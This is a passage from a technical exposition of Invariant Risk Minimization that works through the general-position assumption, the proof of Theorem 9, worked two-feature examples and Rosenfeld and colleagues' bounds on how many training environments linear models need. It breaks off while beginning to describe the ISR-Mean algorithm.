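Theorem 4 covers only linear predictors. Kamath and colleagues find that there is, in general, a significant gap between the linear form of invariance behind IRMv1 and the full IRM constraint. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) explains that the relaxed objective therefore accepts predictors that violate the full constraint.

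### The data model

The transfer result is Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues. It assumes that every environment has the form

Y = γᵀZ₁ + ε
X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

Z₁ and Z₂ are vectors of c and q latent features, which the data do not record directly. The observed inputs X are linear mixtures of both, given by a d × (c + q) matrix S. The coefficients γ and the matrix S are the same in every environment. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. Z₂ may be correlated with Z₁ and ε in any way, and these correlations may differ between environments.

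The model also requires that some matrix S̃ recover Z₁ from X. Substituting Z₁ = S̃X into the equation for Y gives

Y = v*ᵀX + ε, where v* = S̃ᵀγ

So v* is the invariant predictor, and its squared error in each environment is the variance of ε. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler version in which S is square and invertible and the variance of ε has an upper limit.

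The three-variable example fits the model with Z₁ = X₁, Z₂ = X₂ and no mixing. We can see what mixing does in the version where Y's noise always has variance 1, which has three environments: the baseline, A (more variance in X₁) and B (more noise in X₂). Suppose we observe U = X₁ + X₂ and V = X₁ − X₂ instead of X₁ and X₂.

ICP then finds no invariant subset of U and V. The variance of Y rises in A, which excludes the empty set. When Y is regressed on U alone, the coefficient changes from 0.5 in the baseline to 0.333 in B. When Y is regressed on V alone, it changes from −0.5 to −0.2. The regression on both variables is equivalent to the regression on X₁ and X₂, which also changes in B. All four subsets fail, although (U + V)/2, which equals X₁, is a simple invariant predictor. A search over linear representations can find this predictor because it can combine variables instead of only keeping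 or dropping each one.

### What the theorem drops from Peters and colleagues

Arjovsky and colleagues present their result as an extension of Theorem 2 of Peters and colleagues, the one that lists interventions under which ICP finds all the parents of Y. Both theorems require Y to be a linear function of certain features plus mean-zero noise independent of those features, but they differ in most other respects.

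| | Peters and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Arjovsky and colleagues, Theorem 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the data | Gaussian in the observational environment | Any distribution with finite second moments |
| Causal structure | Acyclic graph on the observed variables | No graph; Y depends on latent features |
| Noise in Y | Same distribution in every environment | Mean zero, but the variance may change |
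| Training environments | One without interventions, plus interventions of a listed type | Any set in linear general position |
| What the theorem identifies | The set of Y's parents | The coefficients v* of the invariant predictor |

The theorem does not need the Gaussian assumption, but neither do the proofs by Peters and colleagues for interventions on single variables. More important, the theorem allows the invariant features to be latent and the changes between environments to be of unknown type. Its noise condition is also looser, so its model includes the original three-variable example, which ICP cannot handle.

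In exchange, the theorem needs a condition on how the training environments differ. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* explains that the data model guarantees that an invariant predictor exists, but the training environments must also provide enough "coverage" to exclude other predictors.

### Linear general position

Assumption 8 of Arjovsky and colleagues makes the idea of coverage precise. A set of m training environments is in linear general position of degree r if two things hold. The number of environments satisfies

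m > d − r + d/r

and for every non-zero vector x with d entries, the vectors

qₑ = E[XᵉXᵉᵀ]x − E[Xᵉεᵉ]

one for each training environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

Let v be any candidate predictor and let x = v − v* be its error. Then qₑ is half the gradient of the squared error at v in environment e. The condition therefore requires the gradients from the training environments to span more than d − r dimensions at every wrong predictor.

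By Theorem 4, a representation of rank r can make v invariant only if all the gradients at v lie in its null space, which has d − r dimensions. Under Assumption 8, this never happens when v is wrong. The assumption excludes x = 0 because that value corresponds to the correct predictor, which has to remain possible.

Duplicating an environment increases m but repeats a vector qₑ, so it does not enlarge the span. The assumption therefore cannot be only about the number of environments.

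The assumption is difficult to check from data. The gradient at any given v is easy to estimate, but the condition applies to every v except v*, which the method is meant to find.

### The proof of Theorem 9

Let Φ be a d × d matrix of rank r > 0, and let the training environments be in linear general position of degree r. Suppose w is optimal on top of Φ in every training environment, which under squared loss means that

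ΦE[XXᵀ]Φᵀw = ΦE[XY]

Theorem 9 concludes that Φᵀw is invariant over all environments. The proof assumes that the predictor is wrong and derives a contradiction:

1. Since Y = v*ᵀX + ε, the term E[XY] equals E[XXᵀ]v* + E[Xε].
2. Substituting this into the equation above and collecting terms gives Φ(E[XXᵀ](Φᵀw − v*) − E[Xε]) = 0.
3. With x = Φᵀw − v*, the expression in parentheses is qₑ. So Φqₑ = 0, and qₑ lies in the null space of Φ. This is true for every training environment.
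4. The null space has d − r dimensions because Φ has rank r, so the vectors qₑ span at most d − r dimensions.
5. If the predictor is wrong, x is not zero, and by Assumption 8 the vectors span more than d − r dimensions. This is a contradiction, so Φᵀw = v*.

The converse is immediate, since the training environments belong to E_all.

Like the proof for ICP, this one examines the difference between a wrong coefficient vector and the right one. Peters and colleagues relied on an intervention that exposes the wrong coefficient of the youngest variable. This proof doesn't need any single environment to expose the error. Each environment gives a vector that must lie in the null space, and together these vectors span more dimensions than the null space has.

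Requiring r > 0 excludes the zero representation, whose null space is the entire space and therefore contains any set of gradients.

The proof identifies the predictor v*, but not the representation Φ, which may carry extra features that were useless in training. Suppose that in two training environments X₂ is pure noise, unrelated to X₁ and Y. If Φ keeps both variables, w = (1, 0) is optimal in training, and the environments can satisfy Assumption 8 with r = 2. If X₂ becomes an effect of Y in a new environment, w is no longer optimal on top of Φ, because using X₂ would reduce the error there. But the predictor is still X₁, and a representation that keeps only X₁ makes it invariant across all environments.

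### How the count depends on rank

The proof uses only the span condition. The condition on the number of environments makes it reasonable to expect the span condition to hold, and the formula for that number comes from comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns.

Each environment contributes r independent equations, because Φqₑ = 0 and Φ has rank r. The unknowns are the d entries of x and the r(d − r) numbers needed to specify a null space of d − r dimensions. The equations outnumber the unknowns when

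mr > d + r(d − r)

Dividing by r gives m > d − r + d/r.

Take d = 20 inputs and a representation of rank r = 10. There are 20 + 100 = 120 unknowns, and each environment supplies 10 equations. Twelve environments supply exactly 120, which is not enough, so the condition requires at least 13. (Theorem 9 itself asks for "at least" d − r + d/r environments, which would be 12 here, but it also invokes Assumption 8, which requires more than that number.)

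The required number falls as the rank rises:

| Rank r | d − r + d/r for d = 20 | Environments needed | Dimensions that the vectors qₑ must span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 28 | 29 | 19 |
| 5 | 19 | 20 | 16 |
| 10 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| 15 | 6.33 | 7 | 6 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A representation of higher rank has a smaller null space, so fewer gradients are needed to span more dimensions than the null space has. Arjovsky and colleagues find this encouraging because such a representation also preserves more information about the inputs.

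The rank cannot be chosen freely, though, because the correct predictor must be invariant on top of a representation of that rank. This requires the representation's null space to contain the vectors E[Xε] from all the training environments, which describe how the non-invariant features correlate with the noise in Y. Because Z₁ is independent of ε, these vectors always lie in a space of d − c dimensions, where c is the number of invariant features, so a representation of rank c always exists. If the vectors span that space, no higher rank is possible. In that case, with the ten invariant and ten non-invariant features that Arjovsky and colleagues use in their synthetic experiments, the rank can be at most 10, which rules out the last two rows of the table.

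At the other end, rank 1 is the most demanding case. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) restates the theorem for this case, where Φ is a single non-zero vector, as in IRMv1. A set of environments in general position of degree 1 is also in general position of every higher degree, so 2d environments can be enough for any rank. The informal statement by Ahuja and colleagues does not specify the rank and requires more than 2d environments.

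*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes the formula as an upper bound on the number of environments needed. This reading fits the proof, because Assumption 8 covers every non-zero x, but the proof needs only those for which v* + x is a combination of the rows of Φ.

*Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) gives a similar condition in which the number of environments required depends only on the number of non-invariant features. In linear regression, if there are more environments than non-invariant features and the environments are in general position, a predictor whose reweighted losses are equal across them must give the non-invariant features zero weight.

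### Why almost all covariances satisfy the condition

Arjovsky and colleagues prove in Theorem 10 that, for any fixed values of the vectors E[Xᵉεᵉ] and with m above the required number, the tuples of matrices E[XᵉXᵉᵀ] that violate Assumption 8 have measure zero. If the matrices were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the assumption would hold with probability one.

The proof restates the condition as a requirement that two sets of matrices do not intersect. For each non-zero x, let G(x) be the m × d matrix whose rows are the m vectors qₑ. As x varies, these matrices form a flat set W of at most d dimensions. The condition fails exactly when W intersects the set of m × d matrices of rank d − r or less.

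Matrices of low rank are rare. The m × d matrices of rank k form a surface whose dimension is (m − k)(d − k) lower than that of the space of all m × d matrices. This difference is called the codimension. For k = d − r, the codimension is r(m − d + r), which exceeds d exactly when m > d − r + d/r. For smaller k, the codimension is larger.

So W has at most d dimensions, and the low-rank surface has codimension greater than d. Two such sets usually do not intersect, just as two curves drawn at random in three-dimensional space usually do not. With d = 20, r = 10 and 13 environments, the codimension is 30, which exceeds the maximum of 20 dimensions for W. With 12 environments, the codimension is 20, and the sets can meet at isolated points, as two curves in a plane can.

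Dimension counting alone does not prove that the sets are disjoint, because W might be in a special position, just as two curves in three-dimensional space can be placed so that they cross. The proof excludes this case using transversality. Two surfaces are transversal if, wherever they meet, their tangent directions together span the entire space. If their dimensions are too small for that, they are transversal only if they do not meet.

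To show that W is almost always transversal to the low-rank surface, Arjovsky and colleagues show that changes in the matrices E[XXᵀ] can move G(x) in any direction:

- For any non-zero x and any target vector C, some symmetric matrix D satisfies Dx = C. If no entry of x is zero, the diagonal matrix with entries Cᵢ/xᵢ works. Otherwise, rotate the coordinates until no entry is zero, use the diagonal matrix there, and rotate back. The result is still symmetric.
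- Adding a small multiple of D to E[XXᵀ] in one environment therefore moves qₑ toward C. Since each environment has its own matrix, all the rows of G(x) can move independently.
- Thom's transversality theorem states that when the parameters of a family of maps can move its values in every direction, almost every map in the family is transversal to a given surface. Here the parameters are the m matrices and the surface is the set of low-rank matrices.

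For almost all tuples of matrices, then, W is transversal to the low-rank surface and its dimension is too small for the two to meet. Every non-zero x gives vectors that span more than d − r dimensions, as Assumption 8 requires. (The published proof considers ranks below d − r, but its calculation also covers rank d − r, which the theorem needs.)

### What is fixed and what varies

Theorem 10 fixes the numbers m, d and r and, for each environment, the vector E[Xᵉεᵉ], which may have any value. Each matrix E[XᵉXᵉᵀ] ranges over all symmetric positive semi-definite d × d matrices, independently of the others. A symmetric 20 × 20 matrix has 210 free entries, so the matrices for 13 environments have 2,730 in total. In that case, "measure zero" refers to volume in this 2,730-dimensional space.

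Environments produced by a few interventions do not have this freedom. In the three-variable example, a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has three free entries, but s alone determines all of them. The variance of X₁ and its covariance with X₂ are both s, and the variance of X₂ is 2s + 1. Varying s therefore moves the matrix along a line in a three-dimensional space. The line has measure zero, so every set of environments on it could violate the condition without contradicting Theorem 10. Determining whether they do requires a separate calculation.

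This explains why researchers can disagree about how demanding the condition is. Ahuja and colleagues call it a mild condition on the data, which is reasonable if the covariances vary freely. Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, cite it as an example of the strong assumptions that environment-based methods make about variability.

Redundant inputs cause a further problem. The data model allows more inputs than latent features, as in a photograph with thousands of pixels and only a few underlying factors. There is then a non-zero vector x for which xᵀX is zero in every environment, so E[XXᵀ]x = 0 and qₑ = −E[Xε]. For this x, Assumption 8 requires the vectors E[Xε] to span more than d − r dimensions. But the correct predictor can be invariant on top of a representation of rank r only if they span at most d − r. So when inputs are redundant and the assumption holds, no representation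 of rank r yields an invariant predictor, and Theorem 9 is vacuous. The version by Ahuja and colleagues avoids this case by requiring S to be invertible, which makes the number of inputs equal to the number of latent features.

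## When the general-position condition holds and fails in a two-feature example

The three-variable example is small enough to check linear general position by hand. To see which kinds of change satisfy the condition, we give each noise term its own variance and let Y affect X₂ with a coefficient k:

X₁ ← noise with variance a
Y ← X₁ + ε, where ε has variance b
X₂ ← kY + η, where η has variance c

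The noise terms are independent with mean zero, and k is not zero. An environment is a choice of a, b, c and k, and the correct predictor is X₁ in every environment. The calculations in this section are our own, except where we credit a paper.

The predictor v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ equals pX₁ + v₂(kε + η), where p = v₁ + kv₂ is the total weight on X₁, both directly and through X₂. By the ellipse condition of the previous section, a linear predictor is invariant when its variance equals its covariance with Y in every environment. Here this means

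a·p(p − 1) + b·kv₂(kv₂ − 1) + c·v₂² = 0

The vectors in the general-position condition are

qₑ = (a(p − 1), ka(p − 1) + (k²b + c)v₂ − kb)

With two features, only degree 1 matters. Degree 2 concerns representations that keep both features, and the best predictor on those always uses X₂, because X₂ helps to predict ε. Degree 1 requires at least four environments. It also requires that, for every wrong predictor, the vectors qₑ do not all lie on one line through the origin.

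### Changing only the variance of X₁

Suppose b = c = k = 1 and only a differs between environments. The invariance condition becomes

a·p(p − 1) + v₂(2v₂ − 1) = 0

If it holds for two different values of a, both terms must be zero, so p is 0 or 1 and v₂ is 0 or ½. Four predictors satisfy this:

| Predictor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | a + 1 |
| X₁ | 1 |
| ½X₂ − ½X₁ | a + ½ |
| ½X₁ + ½X₂ | ½ |

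All four predictors are invariant for every value of a, so a thousand environments of this kind exclude no more predictors than two environments do. The most accurate of the four is ½X₁ + ½X₂, so IRM returns this predictor, as does ordinary training (ERM).

A stricter test of invariance would not exclude the predictor ½X₁ + ½X₂, because it is the true conditional mean of Y in every training environment. The distribution of Y given X₁ and X₂ depends on b, c and k but not on how X₁ is distributed, so it is the same in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that requiring invariance for a larger family of final rules should exclude more wrong predictors with fewer environments, but no family is large enough to exclude this one.

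The predictor fails once X₂ changes. Its squared error is (1 + c)/4 when the variance of η is c, so it does worse than predicting from X₁ alone when c exceeds 3. If an intervention fixes X₂ at 10 while a = 1, its squared error is 26.25, compared with 1 for predicting from X₁ alone.

Peters and colleagues close this gap in their Theorem 2 by requiring an intervention on every input, but this example has no intervention on X₂. ICP still selects X₁ because it intersects the subsets of inputs that pass its invariance test. IRM has no such step.

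General position also fails here, as it should. For ½X₁ + ½X₂, p = 1 and v₂ = ½, so qₑ = 0 in every environment.

*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives a different condition, which also fails here. A variable is called spurious if it is correlated with the noise in Y when the environments are pooled. The condition requires the least-squares coefficients to differ between at least two environments for every set of variables that contains a spurious one. When Y is regressed on X₂ alone, the coefficient is (a + 1)/(a + 2), which differs between environments, but when Y is regressed on both features, the coefficients are ½ and ½ in every environment.

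### Changing X₁ and the noise in Y together

In the original example, a = b = s and c = k = 1. As the two ellipses in the previous section showed, two values of s are enough to exclude every predictor except X₁ and the null predictor. But the general-position condition fails no matter how many environments are added.

To see why, take the predictors that ignore X₂, and write them as (1 + t)X₁. For these,

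qₑ = s(t, t − 1)

Varying s changes this vector's length but not its direction, so the vectors from all environments lie on one line. The condition fails because it requires them to span the plane.

For most of these predictors, the failure is harmless. A rank-1 representation that produces a non-zero multiple of X₁ must be a multiple of X₁. Its null space is the vertical axis, and qₑ lies on that axis only if t = 0, when the predictor is correct. General position requires the vectors to span more dimensions than any possible null space has, but here they only need to lie outside one particular null space.

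The null predictor (t = −1) is different, because any representation can produce it with a weight of zero. Consider the representation 2X₁ − X₂. Its covariance with Y is 2a − (a + b), or a − b, which is zero in every training environment because a and b are equal there. A weight of zero is therefore optimal in training, but not in a new environment where a and b differ. Theorem 9 would exclude this false invariance if its assumption held. In practice, requiring low error is enough to exclude it, since the null predictor has error 2s and X₁ has error s.

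### Changing all three variances

Now let a, b and c vary freely and keep only k fixed. General position still fails for any number of environments. The predictors responsible are those with p = 1, which have the form

X₁ + v₂(kε + η)

They add noise to X₁ without changing its total weight, so their errors are uncorrelated with X₁ in every environment. The first entry of qₑ is then always zero, so all the vectors lie on the vertical axis.

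Three environments can still identify the correct predictor. If their triples (a, b, c) are linearly independent, the invariance condition holds in all three only if p(p − 1), kv₂(kv₂ − 1) and v₂² are each zero. This leaves only X₁ and the null predictor. If the ratio of a to b also differs between environments, no non-zero representation is uncorrelated with Y in all of them, so the false invariance of 2X₁ − X₂ disappears. The conclusion of Theorem 9 then holds even though its assumption fails, so general position is sufficient but not necessary.

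The environments used earlier to illustrate ICP are an example. With k = 1, their triples are (1, 1, 1) for the baseline, (4, 1, 1) for environment A and (1, 1, 4) for environment B. These triples are linearly independent, and the environments also satisfy Peters and colleagues' condition on noise interventions. Theorem 9 does not cover these environments, because rescaling the noise never changes k. Theorem 9 therefore does not include all the cases that Theorem 2 covers, although Arjovsky and colleagues present it as going beyond Theorem 2.

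Two environments are not always enough, even if more than one variance changes. With k = 1 again, the predictor 0.465X₁ + 0.517X₂ (rounded) is invariant over the baseline (1, 1, 1) and a second environment (4, 1, 1.2). Its squared errors are about 0.50 and 0.56, lower than X₁'s error of 1 in each, so IRM would choose the wrong predictor.

The condition of Fan and colleagues does hold for this pair, because the coefficients change between environments both when the predictor uses X₂ alone and when it uses both features. Given unlimited data and a large enough penalty, their method would exclude the wrong predictor. It penalizes correlation between the prediction error and each feature the predictor uses, separately in every environment. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the whole prediction would reduce the error, so a positive correlation with one feature can offset a negative correlation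 with another.

### When k changes too

If k also varies, almost every choice of four environments satisfies general position. The total weight p = v₁ + kv₂ now differs between environments whenever v₂ is not zero, so a predictor that uses X₂ can no longer have p = 1 in all of them. More generally, for any fixed value of kb, varying a, k and c can change the three entries of E[XXᵀ] independently, as Theorem 10 requires.

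The result for fixed k is consistent with Theorem 10, because sets of environments that share k have measure zero. Four environments have 16 parameters, but only 13 are free if they share k.

In this example, general position never holds if the environments differ in the equation of only one input. If they differ only in the equation for X₂, X₁ and the noise in Y stay the same. The condition then fails even when k and c vary freely, because qₑ equals (b, 0) in every environment for the predictor (1 + b/a)X₁. If the environments differ only in the equation for X₁, the condition fails because they share the same k.

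### What "measure zero" leaves out

Later papers repeat the measure-zero result without this qualification. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* says the assumption "holds almost everywhere". Ahuja and colleagues write that it "merely requires non-co-linearity" of the training environments. Just before that, they work through the three-variable example with s = 1 and s = 2, a family in which the assumption fails for any number of environments.

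Many researchers in causality treat the process that produces each variable from its direct causes as a separate mechanism. They expect a change of environment to alter only some of these mechanisms, so they do not expect covariances to vary freely. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses the hypothesis that only some mechanisms change to infer causal structure.

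The idea is still in use. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which applies its method to social surveys, uses a prior that gives each mechanism a small expected probability of changing in a new domain. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that each mechanism has a probability below one half of differing between two contexts.

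These are modeling assumptions, and real environments may not change this way. But if they do, probability-one statements about unrestricted covariances are of little use for the environments a researcher is likely to have, because the covariances may lie in the exceptional set when most of the equations stay the same. Whether the correct predictor is still identifiable then depends on which equations changed. In the two-feature example, changing only X₁ leaves a wrong predictor that beats the correct one, but changing only the equation for X₂ does not, provided that there are enough environments and both k and c vary freely.

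### The synthetic experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a larger version of the three-variable example. They replaced X₁ and X₂ with blocks of ten features each, with random Gaussian coefficients linking the first block to Y and Y to the second. Three yes-or-no choices gave eight setups:

- The method received the features themselves or a version mixed by an orthogonal matrix.
- All variables were observed, or a hidden ten-dimensional variable also influenced both blocks and Y.
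- Either the noise in Y changed between environments and the noise in the second block stayed fixed, or the reverse. (The paper calls the first option "homoskedastic", a term that normally means constant noise.)

In each experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from three training environments, e = 0.2, 2 and 5, where e sets the scale of the noise terms that vary. They compared IRMv1 with ERM and ICP by the squared error of the estimated weights on the causes of Y and by the size of the weights on the effects of Y, which should be zero.

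In the reported experiments, IRM estimated the weights on both causes and effects most accurately in all eight setups, and in most cases was orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM. ICP rejected most variables as causes, so its errors were small for the weights on effects but large for the weights on causes.

The comparison with ICP is somewhat one-sided because only one of the eight setups meets ICP's assumptions (constant noise in Y, no hidden variable and unmixed features). The comparison with ERM is more informative because ERM applies to all eight setups without changes.

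Three environments are far fewer than the 13 that the theorem requires for 20 features and a representation of rank 10. More environments of the same kind would not have helped satisfy general position. When all variables are observed, every entry of E[XXᵀ] and E[Xε] is a constant plus a multiple of e², so for any given predictor the vectors qₑ lie in a single plane. General position of degree r requires these vectors to span more than 20 − r dimensions, so it fails for every rank r up to 18.

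The fully observed setups in which the noise in Y changes show why so few environments were enough. Let v₁ and v₂ now stand for the ten weights on the causes and the ten weights on the effects. The invariance condition has the form

e² · (an expression in v₁ and v₂) + ‖v₂‖² = 0

If this holds for two values of e, both terms are zero. The second term is a sum of ten squares, so it is zero only if every weight on the effects is zero. Two environments are therefore enough to exclude all ten non-invariant features, and would also be enough if there were a hundred.

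The first term then becomes ‖v₁‖² = v₁ · γ, where γ contains the correct weights. The solutions form a nine-dimensional sphere, which includes the null predictor and predictors that use only some of the causes. The correct predictor has the lowest error of these, so IRM selects it. In these setups, invariance only has to remove the effects of Y, and minimizing the error selects among the remaining predictors.

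Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem "pessimistic" and note that two environments are often enough. They suspect that two are enough when the mean of Y given the representation cannot match in both unless the representation captures the causal relationship. The sphere of solutions shows that even this is more than IRM needs, since predictors that use only some of the causes can match too. The experiments also did not test the most difficult case, in which only X₁ changes, because the noise in either Y or the second block varied along with the first block in every setup.

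*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by three of the four original authors, tests a similar problem. Its first test has five causes and five effects of Y, and three environments with 10,000 samples each. At test time the effects are shuffled across examples, so a predictor that relies on them would do badly. The oracle in the table is ERM trained on data with the effects already shuffled.

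| Environment | ERM | IRMv1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Noise variance 1.5 | 14.25 | 11.98 | 11.27 |
| Noise variance 2 | 24.22 | 21.27 | 19.93 |

IRMv1 came much closer to the oracle than ERM did, although its error in the first environment was four times the oracle's. Adding more effects of Y while keeping three environments did not make IRMv1 worse. This agrees with the calculation above, because the noise scales in this test vary in the same way.

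Another of their tests, a classification problem, gave a different result. The non-invariant features separate the two classes along a new random direction in each environment, so the environments can differ along as many dimensions as there are non-invariant features. With three environments and five such features, IRMv1 misclassified nearly half of the test examples. Aubin and colleagues found that it approached the best possible error only when there was about one more environment than non-invariant features.

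## How many environments linear models need

In the classification test by Aubin and colleagues, IRMv1 needed about one more environment than there were non-invariant features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski had already derived this threshold for a similar model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They also proved a lower bound, so their result shows both when IRM succeeds and when it must fail.

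### A Gaussian model for classification

The label Y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Given the label, the data have the form

Z₁ = Yμ_c + Gaussian noise with variance σ_c² in each of d_c dimensions
Z₂ = Yμₑ + Gaussian noise with variance σₑ² in each of d_e dimensions
X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

Z₁ contains the invariant features, such as the shape of the animal, and Z₂ contains the non-invariant ones, such as the background. Only μₑ and σₑ² change between environments. The matrix S is fixed and loses no information, so any linear function of Z₁ and Z₂ can be written as a linear function of X. There is unlimited data from each environment.

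When two classes are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and the same variance σ² in every direction, the log-odds of the label are linear in the features, with weights 2μ/σ². The best weights on Z₁ are therefore 2μ_c/σ_c² in every environment, and Rosenfeld and colleagues call the resulting classifier the optimal invariant predictor. The best weights on Z₂ are 2μₑ/σₑ², which vary between environments.

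Their Theorem 5.1 has two parts, where m is the number of training environments:

- If m > d_e, and the environments meet two non-degeneracy conditions, every linear representation with a non-zero final rule that is optimal in all training environments uses only Z₁.
- If m ≤ d_e and the means μₑ are linearly independent, some linear representation that uses Z₂ also satisfies the IRM constraint. It has lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor, under both the logistic loss and the error rate.

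In the second case IRM returns a predictor that uses non-invariant features, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer.

### How a non-invariant feature can look invariant

The proof of the second part constructs the misleading feature. It looks for a direction p in the space of Z₂ along which the class mean is proportional to the variance:

pᵀμₑ = σₑ² · μ̃ for every training environment, with the same constant μ̃

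These are m linear equations in d_e unknowns. If m ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, a solution exists, and we can scale it to length one. The feature pᵀZ₂ then has mean Yσₑ²μ̃ and variance σₑ², so its best weight is 2σₑ²μ̃/σₑ² = 2μ̃ in every environment. The feature's mean and variance change between environments, but the changes cancel in the best weight, which is the only quantity IRM compares.

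A small example has one invariant feature with mean Y and variance 1, two non-invariant features and balanced classes. In environment 1, μₑ = (3, 0) and σₑ² = 1. In environment 2, μₑ = (0, 3) and σₑ² = 2. Let U be the first non-invariant feature plus twice the second. U has class mean 3 and variance 5 in environment 1, and class mean 6 and variance 10 in environment 2, so the best weight on U is 1.2 in both.

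The table gives the error rates of three classifiers that all satisfy the IRM constraint. In the reversed environments, μₑ has the opposite sign.

| Features used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 1 reversed | Environment 2 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Z₁ and U | 5% | 2% | 68% | 89% |
| U | 9% | 3% | 91% | 97% |

IRM would choose the classifier in the second row. The problem gets worse when there are fewer environments than non-invariant features. Any direction of Z₂ orthogonal to all the training means has a best weight of zero in training, so the representation can include it without this being detected in training. The representation can then keep d_e + 1 − m dimensions of Z₂.

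The last row illustrates Theorem 5.3 of Rosenfeld and colleagues. If m ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, a classifier that ignores Z₁ altogether can satisfy the constraint, and it has a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

σₑμ̃ > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c and 2σₑμ̃‖μ_c‖/σ_c ≥ |log(η/(1 − η))|

The first inequality holds only if the misleading feature separates the classes better than the invariant features do. The second always holds when the classes are balanced. In simulations with random means, the first inequality typically held until the number of environments reached about d_e − d_c. When non-invariant features greatly outnumber invariant ones, a classifier that uses only non-invariant features can therefore look better until nearly the full number of environments is available.

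Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested the threshold with d_c = 3 and d_e = 6. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the non-invariant ones allowed 99.8% as long as their correlation with the label held. With up to six environments, IRM generally behaved like ERM and failed when the correlation reversed. With more than six, it did far better under reversal, but training was unstable and often ended at the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

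### One more environment than the theorem requires

The first part of Theorem 5.1 needs a correction. Write a representation as AZ₁ + BZ₂, with final rule w. The rule is optimal in environment e when

σₑ² · BBᵀw − 2Bμₑ = 2Aμ_c − σ_c² · AAᵀw

Because the right-hand side is the same in every environment, the equation is linear in d_e + 2 numbers: the variance σₑ², the d_e entries of μₑ, and the constant 1. If the lists of these numbers from d_e + 2 environments are linearly independent, all the coefficients must be zero, which gives B = 0. With d_e + 1 environments, one combination of coefficients remains free, so a wrong predictor can sometimes satisfy the equation in all of them.

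An example with one invariant feature, Z₁, and one non-invariant feature, Z₂, shows this. Let Z₁ have mean Y and variance 1 in both environments. Let Z₂ have mean Y and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 3Y and variance 5 in the second. The sum Z₁ + Z₂ then has mean 2Y and variance 3 in the first environment, and mean 4Y and variance 6 in the second. Its best weight is 4/3 in both, so it satisfies the IRM constraint although m = 2 exceeds d_e = 1. With balanced classes, its error rates are 12% and 5%, compared with 16% for Z₁ alone. If the mean of Z₂ in the second environment changes sign, the error rate there rises to 79%.

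The example violates one of the theorem's non-degeneracy conditions, so it does not contradict the theorem as written. That condition concerns the ways of writing one environment's mean as a combination of the others, and requires a certain ratio of variances to differ between two environments. With d_e + 1 environments in general position, the means satisfy only one linear relation, so the ratio is always the same and the condition can't hold. With more environments, the other condition fails. It requires that no mean be an affine combination of the rest (a combination whose weights sum to one), but d_e + 2 points in d_e dimensions always include such a mean. The two conditions never hold together, but the linear argument above gives a correct version of the result with d_e + 2 environments.

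If σₑ² is the same in all environments, the original count of d_e + 1 environments is sufficient when their means are in general position, because the equation then forces Bμₑ to be constant. If the variances differ, d_e + 1 environments allow a wrong solution only for some parameter values. The lower bound is correct as stated.

### Comparison with the general-position theorem

Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than d − r + d/r environments for d inputs and a representation of rank r. Rosenfeld and colleagues raise several objections to this theorem.

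The most serious problem is that the theorem covers representations of a given rank r, but nothing ensures that the IRM objective selects one of that rank. A guarantee for all ranks takes 40 environments when d = 20. The argument for the Gaussian model covers every rank at once.

Another objection is that the required number of environments grows with the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs generated by 20 latent features and a representation of rank 10, the formula gives 1,090 environments. This objection is easier to answer in a linear model, because the inputs then occupy only a 20-dimensional subspace. We can find that subspace from unlabeled data and project the inputs onto it, which reduces d to 20.

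Even without redundant inputs, the formula asks for more than the Gaussian model needs. Setting d = d_c + d_e and r = d_c gives

d − r + d/r = d_e + 1 + d_e/d_c

Rosenfeld and colleagues print this as d_e + d_e/d_c, dropping the 1. With ten invariant and ten non-invariant features, the correct value is 12, so the general-position theorem requires 13 environments. Theorem 5.1 gives 11, but the corrected count is 12. The gap between the general-position requirement and the corrected count grows with the ratio of non-invariant to invariant features. With d_c = 5 and d_e = 100, the two counts are 122 and 102.

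Arjovsky and colleagues give no lower bound, so their theorem leaves open whether IRM could work with far fewer environments. In the Gaussian model, it can't if the means are linearly independent. In the regression experiments, two environments were enough to exclude ten non-invariant features, but this doesn't conflict with the bound because additional environments there added no new directions of correlation.

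In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) prove that the lower bound also holds when a full covariance matrix, which includes a random component in each environment, replaces the single variance σₑ². IRM can still select a purely non-invariant feature when m ≤ d_e. In each environment, the feature's weights must lie on an ellipsoid through the origin, as in the linear regression case. For almost all covariances, d_e such ellipsoids in d_e dimensions meet in an even number of points, so they share at least one point besides the origin.

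All these lower bounds concern methods that compare optimal rules. A method that compares other properties of the data can need fewer environments.

### Recovering the invariant subspace

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses the same Gaussian model but works directly with the class-conditional distributions. Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR) relies on the distribution of Z₁ given Y being the same in every environment, a fact that IRM does not use.

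Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, works as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the inputs with label +1 in each environment.
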